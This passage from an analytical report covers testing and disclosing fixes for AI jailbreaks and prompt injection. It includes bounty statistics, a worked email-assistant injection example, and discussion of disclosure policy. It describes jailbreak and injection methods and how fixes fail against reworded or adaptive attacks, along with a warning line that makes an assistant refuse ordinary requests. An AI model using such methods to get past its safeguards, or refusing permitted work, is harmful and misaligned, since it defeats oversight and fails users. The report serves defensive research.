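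The first two rows come close to level 3. The attacker could learn from the defender's replies but apparently did not see the paragraph itself, and an attacker who had read it might have found a way around it.

In another of Jain and colleagues' experiments, the attacker won 31 of 54 contests when the defender had no access to earlier attempts, but only 17 of 54 when it had access to them. Some products keep a conversation going and others start afresh with each email, so the test should match the real product.

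### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Anthropic released in January 2026, probably contains the most thorough test of a jailbreak defence that any vendor has published. The defence is a set of filters that screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the latest version, a monitor that needs little compute checks the model's internal activity and passes suspicious conversations (about 5.5% of traffic) to a larger classifier.

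Anthropic offered outside testers up to $35,000 to make the protected model answer eight forbidden questions. To count as a high-risk flaw, an attack had to produce answers to at least six of them, with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The detail requirement matters because some attacks get past a filter but make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured two attacks on the previous generation of filters. One lowered the model's score on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 49%, and the other lowered it to 32%.

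The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the latest version, or about 43 working weeks for one person, and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk flaw, which took 30 hours to discover. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that made the model answer all eight questions at the required level of detail. The defence therefore reaches level 3 on these questions for this amount of testing.

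Anthropic ran similar campaigns on three earlier versions:

| Version | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| Single classifier that sees the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Latest version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The trend is encouraging, but these figures can't show how much safer the latest version is. The last figure is based on a single flaw. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 flaws on average, and would have produced one or none about 12% of the time by chance alone. Between campaigns, Anthropic also changed the rewards, the help it gave testers and half of the questions, and the filters protected different models.

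According to a footnote, nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-classifier version, but expert testers outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The bounty result was accurate for the people who took part, but it didn't rule out a universal jailbreak.

### Harm to ordinary use

Every test of a fix needs to include ordinary tasks as well as attacks because, as Rando and colleagues point out, a system that refuses every request is safe from jailbreaks but useless.

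Cunningham and colleagues ran the latest version of their filters on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from 1 December 2025. The filters flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal, compared with 0.38% for Anthropic's original system. Some of those requests may have deserved refusal, so the filters would probably block less than 0.05% of harmless requests.

Most finders don't have access to real traffic, but they can write a list of typical tasks. The finder in the example gives the copied assistant 100 ordinary requests, such as summarising a thread or replying to a colleague. The assistant completes 96 without the warning line and 88 with it, so failures triple from 4 to 12. The warning may make the assistant refuse emailed requests that some users want it to act on, such as a colleague's "please send this to Anna".

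The drop could also be luck. If the two runs had used different requests, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of about 0.07, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear about 7% of the time if the line had no effect. Because both runs used the same 100 requests, a paired test is better. *PACE* specifies McNemar's test, which uses only the requests whose result changed. If the line broke 8 tasks and repaired none, the p-value is about 0.008. If it broke 12 and repaired 4, the p-value is about 0.08. The totals are the same in both cases, so the finder needs to keep the result for each request.

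Small samples can miss real harm from a fix, just as they can miss successful attacks. Jain and colleagues checked their provenance paragraph on 30 ordinary responses and found 23 helpful with it and 22 without it. This is reassuring about large side effects, but a sample of 30 could easily miss a loss as big as the finder's 8 percentage points.

### The deployed system

A fix can work in a test and fail in the product. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could act as jailbreaks, however good the classifiers were. A configuration problem like the one in AISI's test of GPT-5.5 could leave users of a live product unprotected.

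The finder's copy has the same weakness, because the real assistant may have a longer system prompt, extra filters or a different way of presenting emails to the model, and any of these could change the result. Until somebody repeats the test on the product, the 0 of 20 and the 11 of 100 apply only to the copy. In practice, the company has to run this test or let the finder run it after the change goes live.

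A fix may need to be tested again after later model updates. Timm and colleagues used an expert-guided search to compare universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.3 and its successor, Grok 4.5. The number found for biological misuse fell from 10 to 0, but the number in each of the other four areas stayed about the same or rose, so a vendor that retested only biology would have wrongly reported a complete success.

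### What a lone finder can afford

Requiring a full test may ask too much of the people who find attacks. Many work alone and unpaid, and they already do the public a service by reporting the attack. Almost none of them could organise 1,736 hours of expert testing. If a full test became a condition for suggesting a fix, many would leave out their suggestions, including some good ones.

A finder can stop after any step and report the level reached, and most people who can carry out the attack can also do the first few steps. Showing that a fix fails takes much less effort than showing that it works, because one successful attack is enough.

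The first test is to rerun the original attack with the fix in place. The finder already has the attack and a way to score it, so 20 trials may take less than an hour. If none of 59 trials succeeds, the finder could report an upper bound just below 5% on the attack's success rate.

After that, testing variants of the attack is probably the best use of the finder's time, since so many of the fixes in earlier sections failed against a slightly different attack. Twenty rewordings would be enough to catch a problem like the one in the example. If 11% of rewordings work, a set of 20 has about a 90% chance of including at least one that does. For jailbreaks, the finder can start with attacks that are already public. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of several jailbreak defences, uses such attacks and deliberately does not adapt them. It argues that a defence that fails against off-the-shelf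 attacks can't be claimed to withstand adaptive ones. Passing such a test proves much less than failing it, partly because the vendor may have blocked those exact prompts.

The next step is to run twenty or thirty ordinary tasks with the fix in place. That is too few to detect a small loss in performance, but enough to reveal a fix that makes the product useless. Vendors are unlikely to adopt such a fix, however secure it is.

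A basic adaptive test doesn't take long. Jain and colleagues have released their code, and their contests took less than 7 minutes each on average, with about 28 calls to a model. Twenty contests would take a little over two hours, plus the time to adapt the code to the finder's system. The finder can also spend an afternoon trying to beat the fix by hand, which may well be a harder test than thousands of attempts from an old list, because the finder invented the attack. The finder can then report the hours spent and the number of attempts.

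Outsiders can't test some fixes. A finder who suggests retraining a commercial model can't retrain it, and testing the idea on a small open model would give only weak evidence about the commercial one. That recommendation stays at level 0 until the vendor tests it.

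## Should a fix be published before it has been tested?

Some suggested fixes stay at level 0 because only the vendor can test them, and others because the finder has no time. The finder still has to decide what to do with the suggestion. There are four main options:

- leave it out of the public report;
- include it, with a label warning that nobody has tested it;
- hold back the whole report, attack included, until there is a tested fix;
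- send it privately to the vendor and other known defenders.

### Leaving the fix out

Mukhopadhyay argues for this option in an appendix to *PAST2HARM*, the study of image generators described earlier, calling the lack of a proposed defence a principled choice. Mukhopadhyay's reasons are that an untested defence published beside a new attack "creates a misleading impression of solved problems" and may draw researchers towards one mitigation before anyone understands how far the weakness extends.

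The first reason depends on how well readers can judge a defence from a written description, which even experts find hard. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes successful attacks on thirteen defences that had passed peer review at leading machine-learning conferences. The thirteen were not a random sample, so they don't show how often reviewers accept defences that fail. But the reviewers had full papers with test results, whereas a reader of an attack report may have one sentence of advice and no results.

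The second reason is timing. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, describes a similar view that more work on defence could produce premature, weak or misleading measures while researchers are still working out what the threats are. Zhang thinks this no longer applies to well-studied problems such as adversarial examples. It may still apply to a jailbreak found last month.

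Mukhopadhyay acknowledges that leaving the fix out means developers must work out a defence by themselves. The rule is also hard to follow. The same appendix suggests that developers limit the length of conversations, repeat the system prompt at intervals, or insert text that argues against the harmful request. Mukhopadhyay presents these measures as engineering guidance that developers could use today, but tests none of them in the study.

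The suggested limit on conversation length shows how such advice can go wrong. In the experiments, the harmfulness of the images peaked at about the sixth step and then declined, so a limit of ten steps would cut off only the less harmful images that came after the peak. A limit of four or five steps might work better, but it would also interrupt people with ordinary requests.

### Publishing it with a label

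The main argument for publishing an untested fix is that people under attack need something to do immediately. Incident responders made this argument in January 2006, over a flaw in how Windows handled Windows Metafile (WMF) images. Attackers could use a malicious image to take over a computer. Microsoft had no patch and told users to switch off shimgvw.dll, a component Windows used to display such images.

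By 31 December 2005, the programmer Ilfak Guilfanov had written an unofficial patch that disabled the function behind the flaw. The SANS Internet Storm Center, a volunteer group that monitors attacks, told users to both install it and switch off the component. Tom Liston, a handler at the center, wrote, "You need to trust us." Mikko Hypponen of the security company F-Secure quoted this advice and agreed with it in *Internet Storm Center recommends Ilfak too* (2006).

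Others disagreed, according to Computerwoche's *What you need to know about the WMF vulnerability*, eWeek's *Microsoft: Beware of Third-Party WMF Patch* and articles archived on the Information Security News mailing list.

| Organisation | Advice on the unofficial patch | Reason or alternative |
|---|---|---|
| SANS Internet Storm Center | Install it | The situation was bad and would get worse |
| F-Secure | Install it | Its staff had checked the code and found that the patch worked |
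| US-CERT, the US government's response team | No recommendation, but a link to the patch | None reported |
| Microsoft | Wait for the official update | It could not vouch for the patch's quality |
| Gartner, a research company | Don't install it | Block WMF files and prepare to test the official update quickly |
| Sophos | Businesses should not install it | "For testing reasons" |

Gartner's objection would have applied even to a perfect patch. Information Security News reported that users would have to install the patch and then remove it within days, which gave them two chances to make a mistake.

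Microsoft had promised a tested update for 10 January. According to eWeek's *Microsoft Back in WMF Hot Seat*, it released the update on 5 January, shortly after it finished testing, as attacks spread. The Storm Center had collected more than 200 different exploits that week. People who followed Microsoft's advice waited about five days longer than those who installed Guilfanov's patch immediately.

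This is a good precedent for publishing a fix that the vendor hasn't tested, but a weaker one for publishing a fix that nobody has tested. In *Updated version of Ilfak Guilfanov's patch*, the Storm Center reported that it had reverse engineered and reviewed the patch. F-Secure had also installed the patch on all its own computers. Neither could test it on every kind of business system, and ADTmag's *WMF flaw provokes headaches workarounds* (2006) reported that Stephen Northcutt of the SANS Institute advised organisations to test it themselves. The Storm Center withdrew one faulty version of the installer, and Eckelberry's *We take a quick look at the Microsoft hotfix* (2006) passed on an unconfirmed report that the patch had disrupted printing.

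The Storm Center also told people to keep Microsoft's precaution in place when they installed the unofficial patch. This was wise because if one measure failed, the other could still protect them. Outside experts told Computerwoche that the component Microsoft wanted users to switch off only passed images on to another part of Windows, which an attacker could reach directly. Once the official update was out, Sachs explained in *Microsoft Patches Released* how to remove the unofficial patch.

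The argument from urgency is weaker for many AI fixes. Windows users could install Guilfanov's patch themselves, but people who use a commercial chatbot can't act on a suggestion to retrain the model or edit its system prompt, however urgent the attack. The argument is stronger when readers can act on the advice, for example by changing an assistant's permissions. It also applies to companies that build assistants on somebody else's model, because they write the system prompt themselves.

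### Waiting for a tested fix

A published attack can help attackers the same day, but it may not help defenders until they have a fix that works. This is the best reason to hold back the whole report. Waiting also avoids untested advice, because the public learns about the attack and a tested fix together.

Few people defend waiting for a fix before publishing every flaw, but many follow some version of this rule when the vendor can fix the problem. In *Why I attack*, Carlini (2024) recommends giving the vendor time if a flaw is "patchable", meaning that the people who run the system can stop anyone from exploiting it. Carlini and colleagues found a way to copy part of a language model through OpenAI's programming interface, and OpenAI made a fix before the researchers published. As a student, Carlini found a flaw in the University of California, Berkeley's enrolment system that would have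 let him change other students' records. He kept it secret for four years because the system was hard to repair and students had no choice about using it.

Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the security company Praetorian publishes its full report as soon as the vendor releases a patch or mitigation, and normally after 90 days if the vendor has released nothing. The fix doesn't have to pass a test first, so Praetorian could publish its report alongside a fix that doesn't work.

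Many AI flaws may never have a full fix. A finder who waited for one before publishing could keep an attack secret for years, while attackers found it independently and users had no warning. If publication required a tested fix, a vendor could also delay it indefinitely by never testing anything.

Carlini recommends publishing a flaw immediately if nobody can fix it. His example is Glaze, a tool that makes small changes to artists' images to stop companies from training useful models on them. Carlini helped write an attack on Glaze. Once an artist has posted a protected image, a company can save a copy and wait for an attack that removes the protection. An improved version of Glaze can't change that saved copy. Delaying publication would have let more artists post images they believed were safe.

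Finders can also publish the finding but hold back the tools. The 2026 USENIX Security Symposium's call for papers normally requires researchers to share their code and data, but lets them withhold attack methods until defences are in place, provided they explain why.

### Telling only the vendor and known defenders

The vendor can usually test a suggested fix better than anyone else. Sending it privately lets the vendor use it without encouraging the public to rely on it.

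Sharing a suggested fix privately before publication worked well for an attack on training data that Carlini describes. Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses, and some of those addresses had expired. An attacker could buy them, replace the images, and so influence any model trained on the dataset. The researchers told the datasets' owners about the problem and suggested integrity checks, which can reveal whether a file has changed. The owners added the checks before the paper came out.

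The researchers could do this because they knew who maintained the datasets. Someone who finds a prompt injection that works on hundreds of assistants built by different companies won't know everyone who needs the advice, and anyone may be running a copy of an open model. USENIX recommends that researchers consider a coordinator, such as CISA, when a flaw affects many organisations, but coordinators can't contact people they don't know about either. A vendor may also ignore the message. xAI sent only an automated reply when Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak, so a fix suggested in that email might not have reached anyone else.

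Finders can combine private disclosure with the other options. For example, they might send the vendor a detailed retraining proposal and publish only the steps users can take themselves.

### Do reviewers ask for defences?

If reviewers expect every attack paper to suggest a defence, authors have a reason to add one they haven't tested. There is only limited evidence of this pressure.

Neither USENIX call for papers requires a new defence. The USENIX call asks authors for a threat model, a discussion of ethics, and a statement of whom they told about any vulnerabilities and what happened next. USENIX's *WOOT '26 Call for Papers*, for a conference devoted to attacks, asks what authors have done or plan to do about the flaws they found, such as telling the vendor. ICLR Blogposts' *do not write jailbreak papers* says jailbreak papers should reveal a weakness in a model or defence that somebody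 claims is robust, which is also a request for better attacks.

Individual reviewers may expect an attack paper to discuss defences. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) quotes a reviewer who criticised an attack paper for having "no discussion on plausible defenses". According to a critique printed with the quotation, the paper did discuss how future defences might need to change, for instance through training on longer conversations, even if it introduced no new defence. One review doesn't show how common the complaint is, but it suggests that authors could satisfy such a reviewer with a paragraph of untested ideas.

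Security conferences publish many attack papers. Zhang classified the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security research. Those from security venues included 189 attack papers and 90 defence papers, while those from AI venues were more evenly split, at 332 and 297. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) reports 21 attack papers and 4 defence papers on one type of attack at two major security conferences in 2023. We can't tell from these counts how many attack papers also contain untested fixes, because Zhang classified each paper by its main contribution.

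Zhang explains the imbalance by noting that an attack needs to succeed only once, on one version of one model, while reviewers expect a defence to work across many models and against attackers who adapt. Reviewers therefore scrutinise a defence closely when it is the main subject of a paper, but they may barely check the same idea in the last paragraph of an attack paper, because their decision to accept or reject the paper doesn't depend on it.

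### A simple model of the trade-off

A rough calculation shows when an untested fix could do more harm than good. Let p be the chance that the fix works and e the share of the risk it removes if it does. Let a be the share removed by a safer precaution, such as switching the feature off, and q the share of readers who would give up that precaution and rely on the fix. If every reader applies the fix, then

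average gain = p·e − q·a

Every reader gains p·e on average from the fix, and those who give up the precaution lose a.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the fix has a 30% chance of working and would remove 80% of the risk, while the precaution removes 95%. The average gain is 0.24 − 0.95q, so publishing the fix does harm once q exceeds about 0.25 (0.24 ÷ 0.95).

Suppose that 1,000 companies run email assistants like the one in the earlier example and can edit their own system prompts. A report suggests the warning line, and all of them add it. On average, this removes as much risk as making 240 companies completely safe. If 200 companies restore the assistant's permission to send mail because they trust the line, they lose protection equivalent to making 190 companies safe, leaving a net gain of 50. If 300 companies do so, the net loss is 45. Each company that restores the permission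 goes from 5% of the original risk to an average of 76%, about 15 times as much.

The result depends heavily on the quality of the precaution and on whether anyone has tested the fix.

| Situation | p | e | a | Publication does harm once q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untested fix, strong precaution | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 25% |
| Untested fix that is unlikely to work, strong precaution | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 8% |
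| Untested fix, weak precaution | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Fix that has done well in tests, strong precaution | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 76% |
| Untested fix, no precaution available | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 | Never, in this model |

Most of the AI defences that outsiders tested with adaptive attacks failed, so p = 0.3 may well be too high for a one-line suggestion.

A positive average can also come with a large risk, because everyone gets the same fix and a failure affects all of them at once. With q at 0.2, publication has a small average gain of 0.05, but it would most likely do harm, since there is a 70% chance of a loss of 0.19 and a 30% chance of a gain of 0.61.

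The formula assumes that readers who don't switch were never using the precaution. A company that leaves sending disabled and also adds the warning line gains very little, because disabling sending has already removed most of the risk. If half the companies did this, and the line removed the same proportion of whatever risk was left, publication would do harm once about 13% of all the companies switched. The Storm Center's 2006 advice avoided the problem by telling people to use both measures, which keeps q low if they follow it.

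The model leaves out at least three things:

- **The cost of the precaution.** An email assistant that can't send mail is much less useful, and many companies would turn the permission back on after a while anyway. The fix is then responsible for less of the lost protection than the model suggests.
- **Side effects of the fix.** The warning line, for example, may make the assistant fail more ordinary tasks, as the earlier test on a copy suggested.
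- **What attackers learn.** A suggested fix can reveal the cause of a flaw and tell attackers which defence to prepare for. This matters most when the report withholds the details of the attack, since a full description would already tell them a good deal.

The model also doesn't account for mistakes that can't be undone. A company can turn sending off again when it learns that the warning line has failed, but it can't recover mail that has already leaked. An artist who posted images because of Glaze can't make them private again.

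### Do readers heed labels?

A label is meant to reduce q. No one seems to have directly measured how people respond to an "untested" label on an AI fix, so the best evidence comes from other kinds of warning.

In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt examined more than 25 million security warnings shown to Firefox and Chrome users. Users ignored about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious sites and a quarter of Chrome's. For warnings about insecure connections, they ignored a third of Firefox's and 70% of Chrome's. So warnings can work, but how well they work depends heavily on their design and the type of threat.

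These figures aren't estimates of q. A browser warning interrupts people and makes them choose, whereas a reader can easily skip a label in a report. But a security engineer may read a report more carefully than most people read a browser warning. A reader who ignores the label might also keep the precaution for other reasons.

Labels can also affect how people see items without them. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear, Collins and Rand, 2020) found that when some false headlines had warnings, people rated other false headlines without warnings as more accurate. If only careful finders label their untested fixes, readers might assume that everyone else's fixes have passed a test. The effect disappeared when some true headlines were also marked as verified, which suggests that reports should label tested fixes too.

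A label also has to stay with the advice when other people repeat it. Press coverage of the Comet flaw left out Brave's caution about the fix, so readers of those stories didn't see it.

People sometimes rely on a weaker measure in place of a stronger one. Rackspace relied on Microsoft's temporary Exchange rule while it held off on the full patch, which shows that a substitution like the one in the model can happen in a large company with professional administrators. Because the rule was official advice, we can't infer from this case what a label would have changed.

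### Where the positions differ

Mukhopadhyay's argument and the Storm Center's are compatible, although they appear to conflict, because they address different situations. Mukhopadhyay was mostly concerned with commercial image generators, which only their developers can retrain. The Storm Center was advising administrators whose computers were already at risk and who could install a patch the same day.

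People disagree about labels mainly when readers can apply an untested fix but already have a safer precaution. Supporters of labelling must assume that most readers will keep the precaution, while supporters of leaving the fix out think too many will drop it, and neither side has good data on this.

Whether to wait for a tested fix depends mainly on whether attackers already know about the flaw. Secrecy was of little use with the WMF flaw because attackers were already exploiting it. It may be very useful for a jailbreak that only the finder knows about, provided the vendor is working on a fix. Private disclosure depends more on whether the finder can reach the people who need the advice, which is realistic for one company's chatbot but not for a widely copied open model.

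The case against untested advice is also weaker when the advice is the safer precaution. Advice to turn off the assistant's permission to send mail may be as untested as the warning line, but a company that follows it doesn't give up any stronger protection. If the advice doesn't work, the company loses a convenient feature for a while but is no less safe than before, unless it has become less careful in other ways.

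## Which parts of coordinated vulnerability disclosure carry over to AI?

Most steps in coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) still make sense for AI models, but few work unchanged. CVD developed around software that usually fails the same way each time and has a version number users can check. AI models' outputs vary from one try to the next, vendors can change hosted models without telling anyone, and one attack may work on several companies' models. Some of the underlying weaknesses may also have no complete fix.

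| Part of CVD | What carries over | What breaks | What people have proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private channel | Warning the vendor first | Many vendors have no channel or exclude jailbreaks | Year-round channels with a published scope |
| Reproduction | Repeating the attack to confirm it | One attempt shows very little, and the model may have changed | Automated checks and an independent panel for disputes |
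| Bounded embargo | A fixed end date | Some attacks stay dangerous after the date passes | Publishing a general account and withholding the working attack |
| Versioned patch | Changing the product to stop the attack | Users can't see the version, and the fix may be partial | More emphasis on mitigations |
| Notice to all affected vendors | Telling them at the same time | Confidentiality terms, and copies that nobody can trace | A clearinghouse for jailbreaks |
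| Public advisory | Telling users about the risk | Hosted services rarely get a CVE entry | A catalogue of AI flaws and a severity scale for jailbreaks |

### A private channel

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies taken from product lists by the research company Gartner. They found that 36% had no public way to report a flaw, and only 18% mentioned AI problems in their policies. Among companies that provide models, 8% had no reporting channel and 48% mentioned AI.

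The policies that mentioned AI differed about which flaws they would accept.

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

These counts are small and stop at August 2025, but the pattern is fairly clear. Vendors readily accept reports of flaws that resemble conventional ones, in which an outsider gains access to somebody else's data or property. They are much less willing to accept reports that a user made the model produce something it shouldn't. Yet Piao and colleagues found that most of the real incidents they examined concerned content safety.

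According to Piao and colleagues, Google excludes jailbreaks from its bounty on the grounds that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that complete mitigation may be infeasible. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google also says such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". The first reason holds when someone gets a chatbot to swear, but not when they get help with a weapon, because other people then suffer the harm.

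Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute that the work has to take long, since some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both sides may be right, because OpenAI worked to mitigate the particular jailbreaks that AISI reported in GPT-5.6, yet AISI found new ones in every round of testing. Either way, a vendor can accept a report without paying for it or promising a complete fix.

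Google relies instead on reporting tools inside its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these, they found a form for legal complaints and a "thumbs-down" button with a few labels. Neither let them describe the method behind a jailbreak or guaranteed a response. A finder would also have nowhere to suggest a fix.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that by August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. They also write that a finder outside the bounty programmes has no safe way to send a developer a jailbreak for chemical or biological weapons. That is slightly too strong, because Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) links to a form for universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats.

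Finders need legal protection as well as an address for their reports, particularly if they want to check a fix, because retesting means attacking the product again. Piao and colleagues found a promise of such protection in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of the others. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that these promises may not cover jailbreaks, since vendors often exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

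Some vendors ask for suggested fixes. Piao and colleagues identified nine vendors that did the most to encourage AI reports, and three of them told finders to propose mitigations. One wanted "appropriate and valid recommendations". A finder could meet such a request with an untested fix, so a vendor that wants useful advice should also ask how the finder tested it.

AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, a joint post with the NCSC from September 2025, considers how far ordinary disclosure practice can help with attacks that bypass AI safeguards. The two agencies welcomed public programmes for reporting these attacks but warned that sorting the reports could take a lot of work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They advise vendors to define the scope clearly, and to look for and deal with weaknesses themselves before inviting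 outsiders. The agencies drew partly on AISI's experience of judging a public red-teaming contest, Professional Security reports.

The agencies recommend disclosure programmes for AI safeguards, but they also list how vendors should mitigate reported weaknesses as a question for further research. In conventional CVD, that question is more or less settled, because the vendor corrects the code.

### Reproduction

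Vendors still need to reproduce a reported attack, but a single attempt can easily mislead them. If the company in the email example tried the hidden instruction only once, there would be a 60% chance that the attack failed, and the company might close a valid report. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, a vendor would need 6 independent tries for an attack that works 40% of the time, 29 for one that works 10% of the time, and 149 for one that works 2% of the time.

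According to Piao and colleagues, Meta excludes AI issues that "cannot consistently be reproduced". A strict reading would rule out the email attack, even though an attacker who sent ten such emails would almost certainly succeed at least once. The condition is more reasonable if "consistently" means that the vendor gets a similar success rate over a similar number of trials.

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) points out that people expect machine-learning systems to make some mistakes. A report that a spam filter missed one email is of little use to its developer, and thousands of missed emails may only mean the filter needs more training data. A report becomes valuable when it describes an easy, repeatable way around the filter.

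Likewise, one successful attack after a fix doesn't show that the fix is worthless, since the fix may have reduced the success rate from 40% to 2%. Whether that is good enough depends on the harm and on how often an attacker can try. Cattell and colleagues say that AI systems lack the distinct exploited and non-exploited states that conventional software usually has.

This leaves plenty of room for disputes. Cattell and colleagues worry that vendors could reject valid reports on statistical grounds that outsiders have no way to check, and that finders could submit alarming reports that reveal no real flaw. They propose several changes to CVD:

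- Developers would publish a fuller description of what each model is and isn't meant to do, so that people can agree on what counts as a flaw.
- An automated process would help to reproduce reports.
- An independent panel would settle disagreements.

The proposed automated process is meant to check whether a flaw is real, but it could also help check fixes. If a vendor reran each reported attack after every model update, it would notice when an old fix stopped working. Passing these tests would be only level 1 evidence, because they would repeat known attacks.

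CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published *Securing AI* before ChatGPT existed. The paper recommended that finders supply working attacks, because defenders often can't tell whether a machine-learning system is vulnerable without trying one. It also noted that two users' systems may have different flaws even if they share a base model, since systems adapt to their users. Today, if an assistant has its own system prompt, tools and memory, the vendor may need to copy the finder's settings to reproduce the attack.

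CSET thought that attacks on machine learning were brittle and useful mainly as warnings. That judgement now looks wrong for language models. AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5, for example, worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied.

### A bounded embargo

CVD embargoes normally end on a set date, whether or not the vendor has fixed the vulnerability. This suits AI well because Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks.

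Disclosure terms vary widely, even within one company. Under its general bug bounty, Anthropic supports finders' right to publish and asks only that they coordinate the timing with the company. When Anthropic finds flaws in other people's software, it aims to share details within weeks. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote much stricter terms for weapons-related jailbreaks.

| Arrangement | When others may learn of a finding |
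|---|---|
| Anthropic's general bug bounty | After the finder has agreed the timing with Anthropic |
| Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | The same, and the finder may tell other affected vendors |
| Anthropic's bounty for weapon-related jailbreaks | Only with Anthropic's express consent, even after a fix |
| OpenAI's bounty for weapon-related jailbreaks | A confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications |
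| Flaws Anthropic finds in other people's software | After 30 days if critical or high severity, otherwise 45, or after a patch |

Anyone can report through Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme without signing a confidentiality agreement, but Anthropic doesn't pay for reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure after the suspension of Fable 5 led Anthropic to make this programme more open, since the severity of the risk doesn't seem to explain the difference. Another possible reason is that the details of a biological jailbreak are more dangerous to release. That would justify keeping the prompts secret, but it is a weaker reason to stop a finder from talking about a jailbreak that no longer works.

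Strict confidentiality also limits what the public can learn about fixes. If a participant retests a fix and finds that it fails, the agreement may cover that finding too. The vendor can announce that it has fixed the problem, but the people best placed to contradict it need its permission to do so. Vendors also judge the reports they receive. Anthropic, for instance, awards its bounty at its sole discretion, using an internal rubric.

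Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that early publication could do serious harm. They propose agreements that keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but let finders describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Finders could also inform governments, and other developers whose models have the same flaw. Such terms would presumably let a finder report that a fix had failed, though writing this permission into the agreement would be safer.

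A set date doesn't fully resolve the conflict. If the vendor has no working fix when the embargo on a biological jailbreak ends, publishing the full attack could be very dangerous, but saying nothing would give the public a false impression of the product. Describing the attack in general terms is a reasonable compromise, provided the description makes clear that the attack still works.

### A versioned patch

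When a vendor patches conventional software, users can check their version number to see whether they have the fix, and a tester can install the old and new versions and run the same attack on both. Neither is usually possible with hosted AI models. Cattell and colleagues note that once a vendor corrects a problem, nobody outside the company can reproduce it.

If the finder's email attack stops working, the vendor may have fixed it, an unrelated update may have changed the model's behaviour, or a filter may have flagged the finder's account. The finder can't tell which without help. The vendor could help by keeping the old version available for a while, along with a record of what changed and when. This would cost money, and the vendor would need to limit access to a few approved testers because the old version would still contain the flaw.

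One advantage of hosted products is that a fix can reach every user at once, so no customer can leave the flaw open by putting off a patch, as Rackspace did with Exchange. But customers also can't refuse a fix that has bad side effects. When Anthropic added its new classifier to Fable 5, programmers who used the model had to accept more false alarms.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. A tester can therefore keep an old copy and compare it with the new one, but the developer can't make anyone else install the update. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, warns that reports may now have to cover copies that other people have modified and the original developer can't control.

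Even when a vendor can deploy a change, the change may not be a patch in the usual sense. Cattell and colleagues list retraining the model, altering its architecture and redefining its purpose as possible responses to a flaw. Redefining the purpose alone might leave the attack working as before. According to CSET, patches for machine-learning systems often fix a flaw only partly, while being expensive or substantially reducing performance. CSET therefore recommends that disclosures emphasise mitigations over patches, and that finders inform users as well as vendors.

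This advice is sensible, but it makes untested mitigations a bigger problem. A vendor normally does some testing before releasing a patch, whereas a finder can add a mitigation to a report in a minute. If users take on more of the responsibility, as CSET expects, more people will have to judge such suggestions for themselves, and many will know less about the product than the vendor does.

### Notice to every affected vendor

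Conventional CVD already handles flaws that affect many products. A coordinator such as CERT/CC contacts each vendor privately, and they agree on a disclosure date. The same approach could work for jailbreaks that transfer between models, which *Policy Pulse* calls "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs".

At present, confidentiality terms can hinder reporting a jailbreak to every affected developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave could not find clear permission in the OpenAI and Anthropic bounties to report a transferable jailbreak to a second developer. A finder who follows the strictest reading would tell one company and leave the others exposed. This departs from older practice, even at Anthropic. An earlier version of its security policy, archived by the bounty platform HackerOne, promised never to restrict reports of similar flaws in other services.

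Developers can also exchange information directly. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* called for a process for developers to tell each other about significant risks and how to mitigate them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since arranged an information-sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the members to use the agreement heavily and to publish figures on how much they use it.

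Telling a company about a vulnerability doesn't guarantee a response. Piao and colleagues cite a case in which Boucher and other researchers told several companies about an attack that used invisible changes to text against commercial language systems. They received little response, and most of the companies had not implemented a fix by the time the researchers published.

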